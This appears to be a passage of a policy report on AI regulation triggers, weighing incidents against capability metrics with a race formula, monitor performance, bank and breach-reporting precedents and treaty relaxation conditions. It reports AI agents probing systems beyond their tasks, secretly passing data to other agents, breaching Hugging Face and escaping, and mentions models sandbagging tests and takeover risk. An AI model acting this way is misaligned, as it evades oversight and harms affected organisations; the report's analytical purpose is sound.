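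AI companies often respond to attacks by calling for more AI in defence. After hackers used Claude for espionage in 2025, Anthropic argued that the abilities they had exploited also made the model crucial for cyber defence. This is partly true, and defenders should not give up a useful tool. But if every attack becomes an argument for more capable models, attacks will never lead to limits on them. Some defences don't depend on new models. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the Senate hearing how a hacker had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the hacker to the network that runs the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

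### Whether a metric can have the same force

OpenAI's Astra finding is the closest we have to a test of whether crossing a measured threshold can prompt politicians to act. The company announced on 7 August that the model might have reached its highest risk level for hacking. A week later, Lieu's article recounted the Hugging Face breach, mentioned the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and described an agent that had deleted a software company's entire database, but it didn't mention Astra. The Senate hearing and both lawsuits also focused on what agents had done rather than on what a new model could do.

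The comparison is a little unfair to metrics, because the breach had come first and OpenAI announced its own safeguards along with the finding, which left politicians with less to demand. But there are also general reasons to expect metrics to have less political force. A score has no victim, and officials can watch it approach a threshold. That warning is the main advantage of a metric trigger, but it also means that crossing the threshold is neither sudden nor unexpected.

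A demonstration can make up for some of this. The August essay describes a hypothetical drone with new AI-written software defeating ten drones that use the best existing software. Military leaders would understand that much faster than a number on an index. The June export controls are a real example, since they followed a demonstration and not an attack. But officials already had a legal power they could stretch to cover that case, while members of Congress who wanted to respond to the breach needed votes to create a new one.

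That suggests giving a metric legal force before anyone needs it. A regulator required to act at a certain score wouldn't have to persuade the public that the score is frightening. Developers would still lobby against the restriction, but they would have to change the law, and a presidential veto could then block them too.

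## Acting before harm or after it

Legislators who wait for an incident before restricting AI take the risk that the first serious one will not be survivable or will leave them too little time to respond. They could act earlier, on a measurement or a forecast, but the danger might not be real, or they might not understand it well enough to write a useful rule. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how often waiting fails, and OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face breach is the best evidence so far of how much notice a developer might get.

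### A race between warnings and catastrophes

Suppose that warning incidents happen at an average rate of w a year and catastrophes at an average rate of c. A warning incident, for this purpose, is one that gets a government to start responding and leaves it able to do so. The response takes T years. For waiting to succeed, the first event has to be a warning, which has a probability of w/(w + c). Then no catastrophe can happen before the response is complete, which has a probability of e^(−cT). Multiplying the two gives the formula:

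chance of responding in time = w/(w + c) × e^(−cT)

With w = 0.9, c = 0.1 and T = 1, the result is 0.9 × 0.905, or about 0.81. Waiting therefore fails almost one time in five. In 10 percent of cases the catastrophe comes first, and in nearly 9 percent it comes after the warning but before the government has finished.

That calculation assumes the danger stays constant. If c doubles every six months after the warning, the risk accumulated over the year-long response is 0.1 × 3/ln 4, or about 0.22, instead of 0.1, and the chance of responding in time falls to about 0.72. If the doubling starts today, before any warning, the chance falls to about 0.41. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how much the chance of responding in time depends on speed.

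| Response time | Constant danger | Danger doubles every six months after the warning | Danger doubles every six months from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86% | 84% | 58% |
| 1 year | 81% | 72% | 41% |
| 2 years | 74% | 31% | 9% |

A slow response is only modestly less effective if the danger is constant, but it can fail almost completely if the danger is growing quickly. During the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill from 2024, the AI policy publication Transformer warned that lawmakers might be too late if they waited for a model to cross a dangerous threshold and then needed another 24 months to legislate.

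### Where the formula breaks

The formula treats warnings and catastrophes as independent, but the same capabilities probably cause both. It also assumes that the warning rate is known. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to produce 1.7 warnings a year or 0.1. The average is still 0.9, but the chance of responding in time drops from 81 to 65 percent. At the lower rate, which should most worry anyone who expects advanced systems to hide their intentions, the first event is as likely to be a catastrophe as a warning.

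One event can also change the odds of the next. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their controls after July, which should have lowered c without any new law. But in its technical report on the breach, OpenAI predicts that attackers will deliberately copy the use of cooperating agents, which would raise c.

The least realistic assumption is that rates stay constant, because the capabilities that create the danger keep improving. Defences improve too, so c could fall, but a drafter shouldn't count on that.

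A warning also helps only if a government acts on it. If governments respond to one warning in three, the useful warning rate is 0.3 and the chance of success in the original example is 68 percent. Congress's inaction after the breach suggests that one in three may be too high. Finally, if the response has a 70 percent chance of working, the original 81 percent chance of success falls to 57 percent.

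Companies fare better than governments under the formula, because T can be very short when an engineer has the authority to stop a training run. The practical question for a company is whether it would notice the warning in time.

### What OpenAI measured after the breach

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of recorded agent runs using AI monitors that read each agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitors showed that misbehaviour had been increasing during training, weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face's systems.

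During one training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack, agents increasingly probed systems outside the bounds of their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A trigger based on the overall rate would have missed this change. To catch it, somebody would have needed to separate serious messages from trivial ones before knowing which kind would matter.

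The results also depended on the test conditions. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding product, and their tendency to compromise outside systems during the hacking test fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. A regulator who had tested only the public product would have seen almost none of this behavior.

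OpenAI had time to act before the breach. The first message on the agents' improvised message board appeared on 12 May, 60 days before the breach began. Staff first saw signs of trouble about 46 days before it, and they let the test continue after the June alert, which came 14 days before it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

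Before July, OpenAI ran chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs, but not on the tests in which the breach began. In August it concluded that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would be too little warning for a legislature to act on, but plenty for staff working under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts.

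### Why hindsight flatters a monitor

OpenAI's finding is encouraging, but it comes from running a monitor on an attack that its designers had already studied. OpenAI says that for the review it specifically improved the monitors' recall, the share of real cases they catch, for the types of behaviour seen in the incident, "using the hindsight of our investigation". The system it now runs probably benefited from the same work. A monitor tuned this way should do well on the July breach, but that result doesn't show how well it would catch an attack that looks different. OpenAI itself warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

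Hindsight also affects which graphs people look at. Investigators know that this training run ended in a breach, so they read its rising curves as a warning. Other runs may have had similar curves without a breach. Unless investigators examine those runs too, they can't tell how often a rise of that size precedes a breach or where the threshold should have been.

OpenAI's post gives no false-alarm rate, and even a low rate can overwhelm reviewers when there are many agents. A monitor that checked a million agent runs a week and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would raise 1,000 false alarms a week, or about one every ten minutes. If each took half an hour to dismiss, three teams would have to work around the clock to dismiss them all. Managers would then be tempted to raise the alert threshold, and the monitor may miss the next real problem as a result.

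A well-known example from medicine is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alerts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis that doctors had already begun to treat. OpenAI's tuning is a less blatant case, but it also used information that nobody had beforehand.

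The role of hindsight can be overstated, though. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the August report, argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the problem, including the kind OpenAI already used on its customers' traffic. It describes the growing misbehaviour as "not that hidden". One of OpenAI's own results supports this. The company's existing "auto-review" system uses a second model to check risky actions before an agent takes them. When OpenAI ran it on recordings of the incident, it found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested.

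Another of OpenAI's results is much weaker evidence. OpenAI says its commercial safety filters would have flagged the agents' output in the hacking test as unsafe. But those filters detect hacking, which the agents had been told to do, so the filters would presumably also have flagged an agent that stayed inside the test and followed its instructions.

The September escape is a better test because it happened after OpenAI had installed the new monitoring. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and staff stopped the work. Nobody had tuned the system on that escape, but one success can't establish how many escapes it misses or how many false alarms it raises. OpenAI also plans to set severity thresholds for stopping or correcting a training run. If it fixes those thresholds in advance and publishes every alert, including the false ones, outsiders will eventually be able to estimate real lead times.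 For now they have to trust OpenAI's account of the training curves and the May signs, because the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered only 26 June to 13 July.

### The price of acting early

Acting early has downsides even when the danger is real. The June export controls cut off every customer's access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days because of a weakness that, according to Anthropic, revealed nothing other public models couldn't find. Safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's staff as they investigated the attack on their company. OpenAI reports that its training pause brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". A broad restriction lasting years would have far greater downsides, because people already use AI in medicine, science and education.

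*AI pause the case for ASAP* disagrees with people who want a pause eventually but would rather wait, and it sets out their reasons. Researchers who pause at the last possible moment will have the best AI to help them with safety work. There may also be a limited amount of "pausing credit", so a few months used now won't be available when they matter more. And if the world pauses and nothing terrible seems to have been close, the public may turn against safety measures altogether. The essay replies that stopping takes time, so nobody can stop at the precise second they decide it's important.

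Others question whether political support for pauses is limited at all, since a first pause could build the inspection methods and precedents that make a second one easier. Events in 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI paused in the summer and again in September, and the second pause came faster and covered more. But both pauses followed incidents and lasted weeks. If a government stopped development for a year because of a forecast that then looked wrong, people would probably be much less receptive to its next warning.

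An early rule can also cover the wrong thing. *We're Not Ready*, an older essay on pausing, warns that campaigners who demand a pause too soon could get only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers move to others. A government might ban large training runs but leave companies free to improve their algorithms, refine finished models and stockpile hardware. The essay suggests that progress could resume from a more dangerous position when such a pause ended.

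The United States has written rules too early before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving the government guaranteed access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to communicate beyond the reach of the police, and criminals now do. But encryption also made online banking and shopping possible, and court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use this history to argue that governments shouldn't impose such restrictions by default.

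### Evidence and precaution

During the SB 1047 debate, many academics, executives and politicians called for "evidence-based" AI policy. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and co-authors became prominent advocates, and Stephen Casper of MIT and co-authors became prominent critics. The phrase is hard to oppose, but people disagreed about how much evidence, and what kind, a government needs before it may restrict anyone.

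Transformer saw a motive behind some of the calls, since many of the people making them doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe, and nobody could point to one that had happened. If only actual catastrophes count as evidence, governments can act only after the event they most want to prevent. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, had himself said that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

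A more careful version of evidence-based policy avoids this problem. One paper that Transformer quotes calls for a "blueprint" that matches policy responses to triggers, such as specific capabilities or demonstrated harms. Transformer likened this to if-then commitments, which it recommended as common ground because no rule takes effect until the evidence arrives. It wanted governments to require companies to write and keep such commitments, but thought it too early to put specific thresholds into law.

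That compromise does not fully settle the original argument, because two people can both support triggers and still disagree about whether a test score is enough evidence. A government that requires demonstrated harm still faces the full risk in the race formula. If it accepts capability tests, it gets warnings without anyone being hurt, but also more false alarms.

In their report, Bengio and colleagues call the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits for conclusive data. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were all in the group that wrote the report, so people who disagree about the remedy could agree on this description of the problem. The report doesn't recommend a particular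 policy.

One common answer is to collect the evidence first. Dario Amodei has argued that, for loss-of-control risks, governments should begin with transparency laws such as California's and New York's, then use what they learn to write binding rules. He worries that very prescriptive laws will turn into "safety theater". This approach is reasonable if there is time for two rounds of legislation. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, and calls the gradual approach dangerously naive on that schedule. In the race formula, transparency raises the rate of useful warnings but also lengthens the response time, because the binding law comes second. If the danger doubles every six months, the harm from the delay could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra warnings.

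### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build society's resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In cybersecurity this means paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and helping hospitals, schools and power grids that can't defend themselves. For biological weapons it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures help wherever an attack comes from, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether a model is too dangerous to release.

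They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June export controls had all three features. They accept that such measures can sometimes be justified and regard export controls on chips as modest. Their main objection is practical. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that tried to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would need more control each year, first over downloads, then over research, and perhaps over the movement of researchers.

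In the formula, resilience lowers c. Reducing c from 0.1 to 0.05, with the other numbers unchanged, raises the chance of responding in time from 81 to 90 percent. That is about as good as starting the response today instead of waiting for a warning, and resilience still helps if the warning never comes.

Resilience has two weaknesses as a substitute for restrictions. First, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires many agencies, companies and local governments to cooperate, and that the US government is bad at this. They think this is one reason sweeping executive action looks so attractive. Second, their examples mostly concern people misusing AI. Better-protected computers make a hospital safer from hackers, but it is much less clear what preparation would let a society recover from losing control of systems more capable than its defenders.

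They take that possibility more seriously in their more recent work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will, among other things, look for early warnings of AI automating AI research. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and a better result would weaken their case for expecting a slow transition.

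### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, thinks there may be very little time. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

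In lectures in Toronto in November, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people who wanted to stop them could not. A few days later he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (transcript in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

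Under the formula, a constant risk of 10 percent a year adds up to only 27 percent over three years. To reach 50 percent, either the risk has to grow or development has to be faster than the 10 percent figure assumes, and Christiano's remarks suggest both. A constant risk of about 21 percent a year would reach 50 percent in three years. At that rate, a response that started today and took two years would have only a 63 percent chance of being finished in time.

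The response would have to start today because, in Christiano's view, the warnings have already come. He told the audience that the field had seen "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". If he is right, only how long the response takes still matters.

Christiano also thinks responding will get harder. If AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, a company that wants to stop will worry that someone will steal its models or methods and carry on. He doubts that companies' risk assessments or governments' oversight are mature enough to detect problems in time. He therefore wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets. This pause has a more specific purpose than ordinary precaution, because it would make a later, more important pause possible.

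Christiano's numbers are one expert's judgment, and nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers. He has worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone, and as a board member he has little to gain by announcing that his own company is not on track. But other experts with the same information give much lower figures. The incidents don't show how fast the danger is growing. In its September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still ranked the July breach as the most severe activity of its kind that it had found. That could mean that the danger had stopped growing, that better monitoring was catching agents earlier, or that two months is too short to tell.

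### How speed and reversibility decide the argument

The formula can show how much beliefs about speed divide the two sides. For a one-year response, again, with the danger constant at c = 0.1, a government has a 90 percent chance of finishing in time if it starts today and an 81 percent chance if it waits for a warning, so starting early gains 9 percentage points. If the danger doubles every six months from today, the chances are 81 and 41 percent, and starting early gains 40 points.

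If there is only a 20 percent chance that the danger exists at all, the gains shrink to about 2 points if the danger is constant and 8 points if it is growing. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, a government should then accept up to about $18 billion in extra costs to act early in the first case and about $79 billion in the second. A restriction that costs $50 billion would be a mistake if the danger is constant but worthwhile if it is growing. Two officials who agree on the probability, the damage and the cost of the restriction could therefore still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how fast the danger is growing.

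Reversibility matters at least as much. A cyberattack that shuts down ports for a week is terrible, but people can repair the damage, learn from it and write a better law. For harms like that, Bommasani's side has a strong case, because what governments learn from the first incident is worth more than the damage it does. After a takeover in Christiano's sense, nobody would be able to use the lesson. The $1 trillion in the example would then be far too low, and even a small probability of takeover could justify an expensive restriction.

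Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about escalating powers applies most strongly to that last step. If the possible loss is unlimited, the same arithmetic can justify almost any restriction based on almost any fear, both for AI and for the next technology. Anyone who uses the argument should therefore have to state how likely the danger is and which measurements would change that estimate.

Restrictions also differ in how easily governments can undo them. The Commerce Department lifted its June controls in under three weeks, while the encryption controls lasted for years. A temporary limit with a clear end does much less harm than a permanent licensing system if it turns out to be a mistake. Releasing a model's weights is harder to undo than delaying their release, because a company can't recall them once people have downloaded them, so a delay is easy to defend even for someone who is quite sceptical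 of the danger.

People who disagree about these questions could still agree to shorten the government's response time. A government can train inspectors, enact the legal powers and practise using them without restricting anyone. In the worst column of the table, cutting the response time from two years to six months raises the chance of finishing in time from 9 to 58 percent. If the danger is constant, the same preparation raises that chance by 12 percentage points. If there is no danger, the government will have paid some staff unnecessarily.

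## Combining incidents with metrics, and lifting a restriction

A government can use both incidents and measurements to decide when to start a response it has prepared. A rule could restrict a model after either an incident or a high score, or only after both. It could also work in stages, with a high score leading to closer supervision and an incident during that supervision leading to the restriction. Each design leads to different mistakes, and each needs a way to lift the restriction.

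### Either condition, or both

Some invented rates can illustrate the effect of combining a metric trigger with an incident trigger. Suppose a regulator judges each new frontier model. The metric trigger catches 70 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. The incident trigger catches 60 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones.

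If the two triggers err independently, the rates multiply. A rule that accepts either condition misses a dangerous model only when both triggers miss it, or 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent of the time, so it catches 88 percent. It leaves a harmless model alone 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent of the time, so it wrongly restricts 14.5 percent of the harmless models. A rule that requires both conditions catches 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly restricts 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. The last column of the table assumes that one new model in five is dangerous.

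| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric alone | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| Incident alone | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Either | 88% | 14.5% | 60% |
| Both | 42% | 0.5% | 95% |

Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from "both" to "either" catches another 46 percent of the dangerous models and restricts another 14 percent of the harmless ones. If one model in five is dangerous, "either" is better when missing a dangerous model does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, missing a dangerous model has to do about 30 times as much harm.

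For a mild response, such as a week of extra testing, a false alarm does so little damage that "either" is almost always the better rule. A mistaken ban on further development could cost billions, which favours "both" for dangers that society can recover from. But under "both", the restriction can't be triggered until the slower condition is met. If the incident has to involve harm, the regulator can't impose the restriction before the first harm, however early the metric crossed its threshold. "Both" is therefore a poor rule for a danger that could be irreversible, even if its false-alarm rate is low.

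### Why the errors are probably not independent

Both triggers would probably catch a model that is openly good at hacking, because it would score highly and also turn up in attacks. They may also both miss a model that deliberately does badly on tests, since it may hide what it does in use too. In the extreme case, the incident trigger catches only dangers that the metric has already caught. Restricting a model when either trigger fires then catches 70 percent of dangers instead of 88, and the incident trigger adds only false alarms.

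The two triggers could also complement each other better than they would if they were independent, because incidents depend on containment and on a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. If the triggers overlapped as little as their detection rates allow, the "either" rule would catch every dangerous model and the "both" rule would catch only 30 percent.

False alarms from incidents and metrics can also coincide. After a frightening incident, testers may be more likely to treat an ambiguous result as dangerous, and investigators who know that a model has a high score may be quicker to blame it for an attack. If every false incident alarm involved a model that the metric had also wrongly flagged, the "both" rule would restrict 5 percent of harmless models, ten times the rate in the table. Anyone who defends such a rule by citing its low false-alarm rate should have to show that different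 people judge the two conditions using different evidence.

The events of summer 2026 show how the two triggers can complement each other. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI had rated it below its Critical threshold. Astra may have reached that threshold, but it played no part in the breach. A rule triggered by either an incident or a score would have restricted both models, while a rule requiring both from the same model would have restricted neither. If the second rule had counted all of a company's models together, OpenAI would have met both conditions on 7 August. A drafter therefore has to specify whether one model's incident can be combined with another model's score, and how long an incident counts.

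### Supervision first, restriction second

In a staged rule, a metric first triggers supervision that is light enough that many false alarms are acceptable. Inspectors get access to the company's logs, staff have to report near misses, and the regulator prepares the order it might need. The restriction begins if an incident then occurs.

With the numbers above, a staged rule restricts the same models as "both", unless supervision makes incidents easier to find. Suppose supervision raises the incident trigger's catch rate to 90 percent for the models being watched. Suppose it also raises the false-alarm rate for those models to 8 percent, because inspectors who look more closely find more harmless oddities. The rule then restricts 63 percent of the dangerous models and 0.8 percent of the harmless ones.

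Dangerous models that score too low for supervision would still go unrestricted. A bypass can catch some of them by letting a sufficiently severe incident trigger the restriction regardless of the model's score. If the bypass catches a third of those models and wrongly restricts 1 percent of the unsupervised harmless ones, the whole rule catches 73 percent of dangerous models with a false alarm rate of 1.7 percent. That compares well with the metric alone, though the improvement depends on inspectors finding problems.

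Supervision also lets a regulator act on incidents that cause no damage, such as an agent getting past a barrier, because inspectors can see what the agent did. Without supervision, a regulator might reasonably wait for harm because it can't verify much else. The restriction can be narrower under supervision too. AI Futures Project considers a developer that catches its models trying to make the next model share their goals. Slowing down would probably help, but the group thinks it would be more useful to take the misaligned model out of service until good protections are in place.

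### Watching a rate against a tolerance

Some harms, such as psychological harm from chatbots, are ongoing and have no single incident to act on. Bank fraud is similar. No bank expects to eliminate it, so regulators set a tolerable rate and respond when a bank exceeds it.

The EU's payment rules tie an exemption to that rate. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a bank may skip the usual stronger identity check on a low-risk online payment only while its fraud rate for that type of payment is at or below a reference rate. To use the exemption, it must monitor its fraud at least quarterly, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018). If its fraud rate exceeds the reference rate, the bank must tell the authorities immediately and explain how it will lower the rate. It loses the exemption after two consecutive quarters above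 the reference rate, according to a summary of the rule, The Art of Service's *PSD2 SCA RTS-A20*. Waiting for a second quarter gives the bank time to fix the fault and keeps a single unusual quarter from changing how its customers pay.

Gomez and colleagues propose watching the rate of AI harms and cite bank fraud monitoring as a precedent. They also cite the Bank of England, which requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. The 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users who showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts were about 0.07 percent of the total. A rise to 0.09 percent would add about 140,000 people a week, though no individual conversation would stand out as the incident that caused the rise.

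Companies can't yet apply such a rule consistently because they measure different things. Anthropic's closest equivalent is "disempowerment potential", which partly overlaps with OpenAI's category. Anthropic found it in severe form in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million Claude conversations, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues therefore want agreed categories first, then continuous monitoring in place of occasional studies, and only then tolerances. Banks similarly had to agree on categories of loss before regulators could compare them. Without agreed categories for AI, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline.

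A rule that reacts only when a metric rises beyond a set tolerance would also allow the starting level to continue, even if that level is half a million vulnerable users a week. The rule therefore also needs an absolute ceiling, or a tolerance that tightens each year.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan's data breach reports from 2026 show the uses and limits of a rate as evidence. Companies there must report breaches of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator. The commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) lists 166 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in April, 163 in May, 185 in June, 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September. There were 830 in the first 16 days of October.

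At 200 reports a month, more than in any month that spring, 16 days would bring about 107. The October figure is 723 higher, too large a difference to attribute to chance. If companies' reports were independent of one another, chance would usually move the number by about 10 in either direction, the square root of 107. The reports are not independent, since one attack can affect many companies, but even if they arrived in batches of ten, the typical variation would be only about 33.

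A tolerance could have detected the change before October, depending on the baseline. The commission received 1,256 such reports in fiscal 2025, which ended in March, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an analysis by the news site Nippon.com. The table applies an alarm level of 50 percent above normal to three definitions of "normal".

| Baseline | Normal month | Alarm level | First month above it |
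|---|---|---|---|
| Average for fiscal 2025 | 105 | 157 | April |
| Average for April to June 2026 | 171 | 257 | September |
| Average of the previous three months | 211 in September, 250 in October | 316 in September, 375 in October | October |

The choice of baseline moves the alarm by six months. A rolling average adjusts to gradual change, so it raises few false alarms in a growing economy, but it also adjusts to a slow deterioration. Last year's average would have given the earliest warning here, though an alarm in April would have looked false all summer. The regulator's broader statistics use a rolling comparison. MLex's *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says* (2026) reports 6,101 notifications of all kinds in that quarter, 25.7 percent above the average of the previous four quarters. An alarm set at 50 percent above that average would not have triggered.

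For an AI rule, it matters more how much of the rise AI caused, and the count doesn't show that. *Double Trouble* describes many of the breaches as "thought to be" the work of attackers with AI tools. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considered it possible that attackers had used AI to choose targets and break in, as ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports. But the office also found several cases that apparently resulted from poor basic security, according to 梅林 (2026), in *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*. Both explanations can apply to the same breach, because AI helps attackers find companies with poor basic security.

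AI caused about 740 of the 830 reports if it caused all of the increase over the spring average, but it might have caused almost none if attackers had found a few widely shared weaknesses with ordinary tools. Investigators could narrow this range by examining a random sample in depth. If they found good evidence of AI in 40 of 100 reports, the share of all 830 with such evidence would probably be between 30 and 50 percent. They would also need a "can't tell" category, which could be large because attackers who run their own models keep the logs.

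Japan's government didn't need to settle this before it responded. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, promised a package of emergency countermeasures at the end of October. Better passwords and faster patching help no matter who the attacker is, but a restriction on AI models helps only to the extent that models caused the rise and attackers can't switch to others. So an unexplained jump in a rate is a good trigger for defence and investigation, but a weak one for restricting a developer.

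### Counting incidents that share a cause

One event can appear in the Japanese figures many times. When a company hands its data to a contractor, both may report the same breach. According to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a cyberattack on 13 November on KARTE, a service that the company Plaid runs for other businesses, caused breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than were filed in total from April to mid-October. An MM Research Institute survey described in the same article found that breaches at business cloud services rose from fewer than 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November, out of 237 breaches in total.

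The counts can also be too low. The regulator's figures are preliminary and leave out finance and telecommunications, whose companies report through other agencies.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines which computer failures at financial firms are serious. Under its article on *Major incidents*, smaller failures can count as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the conditions for a major incident. The firm reports them in combined form, according to Springlex's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025). The EU's general cybersecurity rules contain a similar test, which Springlex's *Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces.

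Grouping incidents by cause makes a trigger more sensitive to repeated small failures and less sensitive to duplicates. Two minor escapes from the same faulty test environment could add up to one serious incident, and the 2,200 companies affected through KARTE would count as one very large incident instead of 2,200 small ones. An AI rule needs to count separate causes to show whether problems are becoming more common, and victims to show how bad they are.

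The financial test relies on each firm to recognise its own repeated failures. That wouldn't have been enough in Japan, where the victims were separate companies that shared a supplier, and it wouldn't be enough for a fault in a model that thousands of businesses use. A regulator that sees every firm's reports would have to group related incidents. It should also be able to revise the groups later, because the "apparent" cause in the first week is often wrong.

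### What to require before lifting a restriction

A bank whose fraud rate falls back below the reference rate no longer has the problem that caused the restriction. Some AI triggers can reverse in the same way, including the rate at which agents attack decoys. A capability score usually can't reverse, because the model keeps its abilities and the best score in the industry keeps rising. Lifting a restriction triggered by capability therefore has to depend on something else, such as the safeguards around the model.

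In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined "relaxation conditions" for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign the treaty, while some other countries do not. Meeting a relaxation condition would raise the cap, and a big enough increase would amount to ending the treaty. Finke found no ready template for such conditions in eight comparable agreements on weapons and the environment. None specifies what would make the whole treaty unnecessary, and they mainly explain how a country can leave before the treaty's purpose has been achieved.

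Finke graded the possible conditions by four standards: whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether similar conditions have worked before. The table shows four of the conditions.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
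| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A government cites extraordinary events and withdraws | Low | Low | High | Medium |

The "high" rating for verifying an absence of incidents looks generous. Governments can easily count reported incidents, but OpenAI's agents used a German website for months before the public learned of it. Finke also notes that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer.

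### Why a quiet year proves little

An absence of incidents under the treaty would be weak evidence of safety, mainly because people would still be using models about as powerful as today's. A good record with those models is weak evidence about the stronger ones that the cap had prevented. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that relaxing the limit would be safe. It expects a year without incidents 90 percent of the time if relaxing is safe and 80 percent of the time if it isn't, because the restriction prevents most incidents either way. After a year without incidents, it should raise its estimate from 50 to only about 53 percent.

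A year is also a short time to observe rare events. If serious incidents happen at random three times a year on average, one year in twenty will pass without any. A year with no reported incidents is even weaker evidence of safety if some incidents are concealed.

A poor safety record is more useful evidence than a clean one. If existing models keep causing serious incidents, that is a good reason not to allow stronger ones, and Finke accepts incidents as evidence against relaxing a restriction. A sensible rule could therefore let a poor record block relaxation without letting a clean record justify it.

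### Staging an incident to keep a restriction

Finke also warns that somebody who wants a restriction to continue could deliberately cause incidents. A competitor that had fallen behind might want the restriction to last until it caught up, and a foreign government might want the same for its own companies. A campaigner might think another year of safety justified one staged attack. Developers have the opposite incentive, to hide real incidents until the restriction ends.

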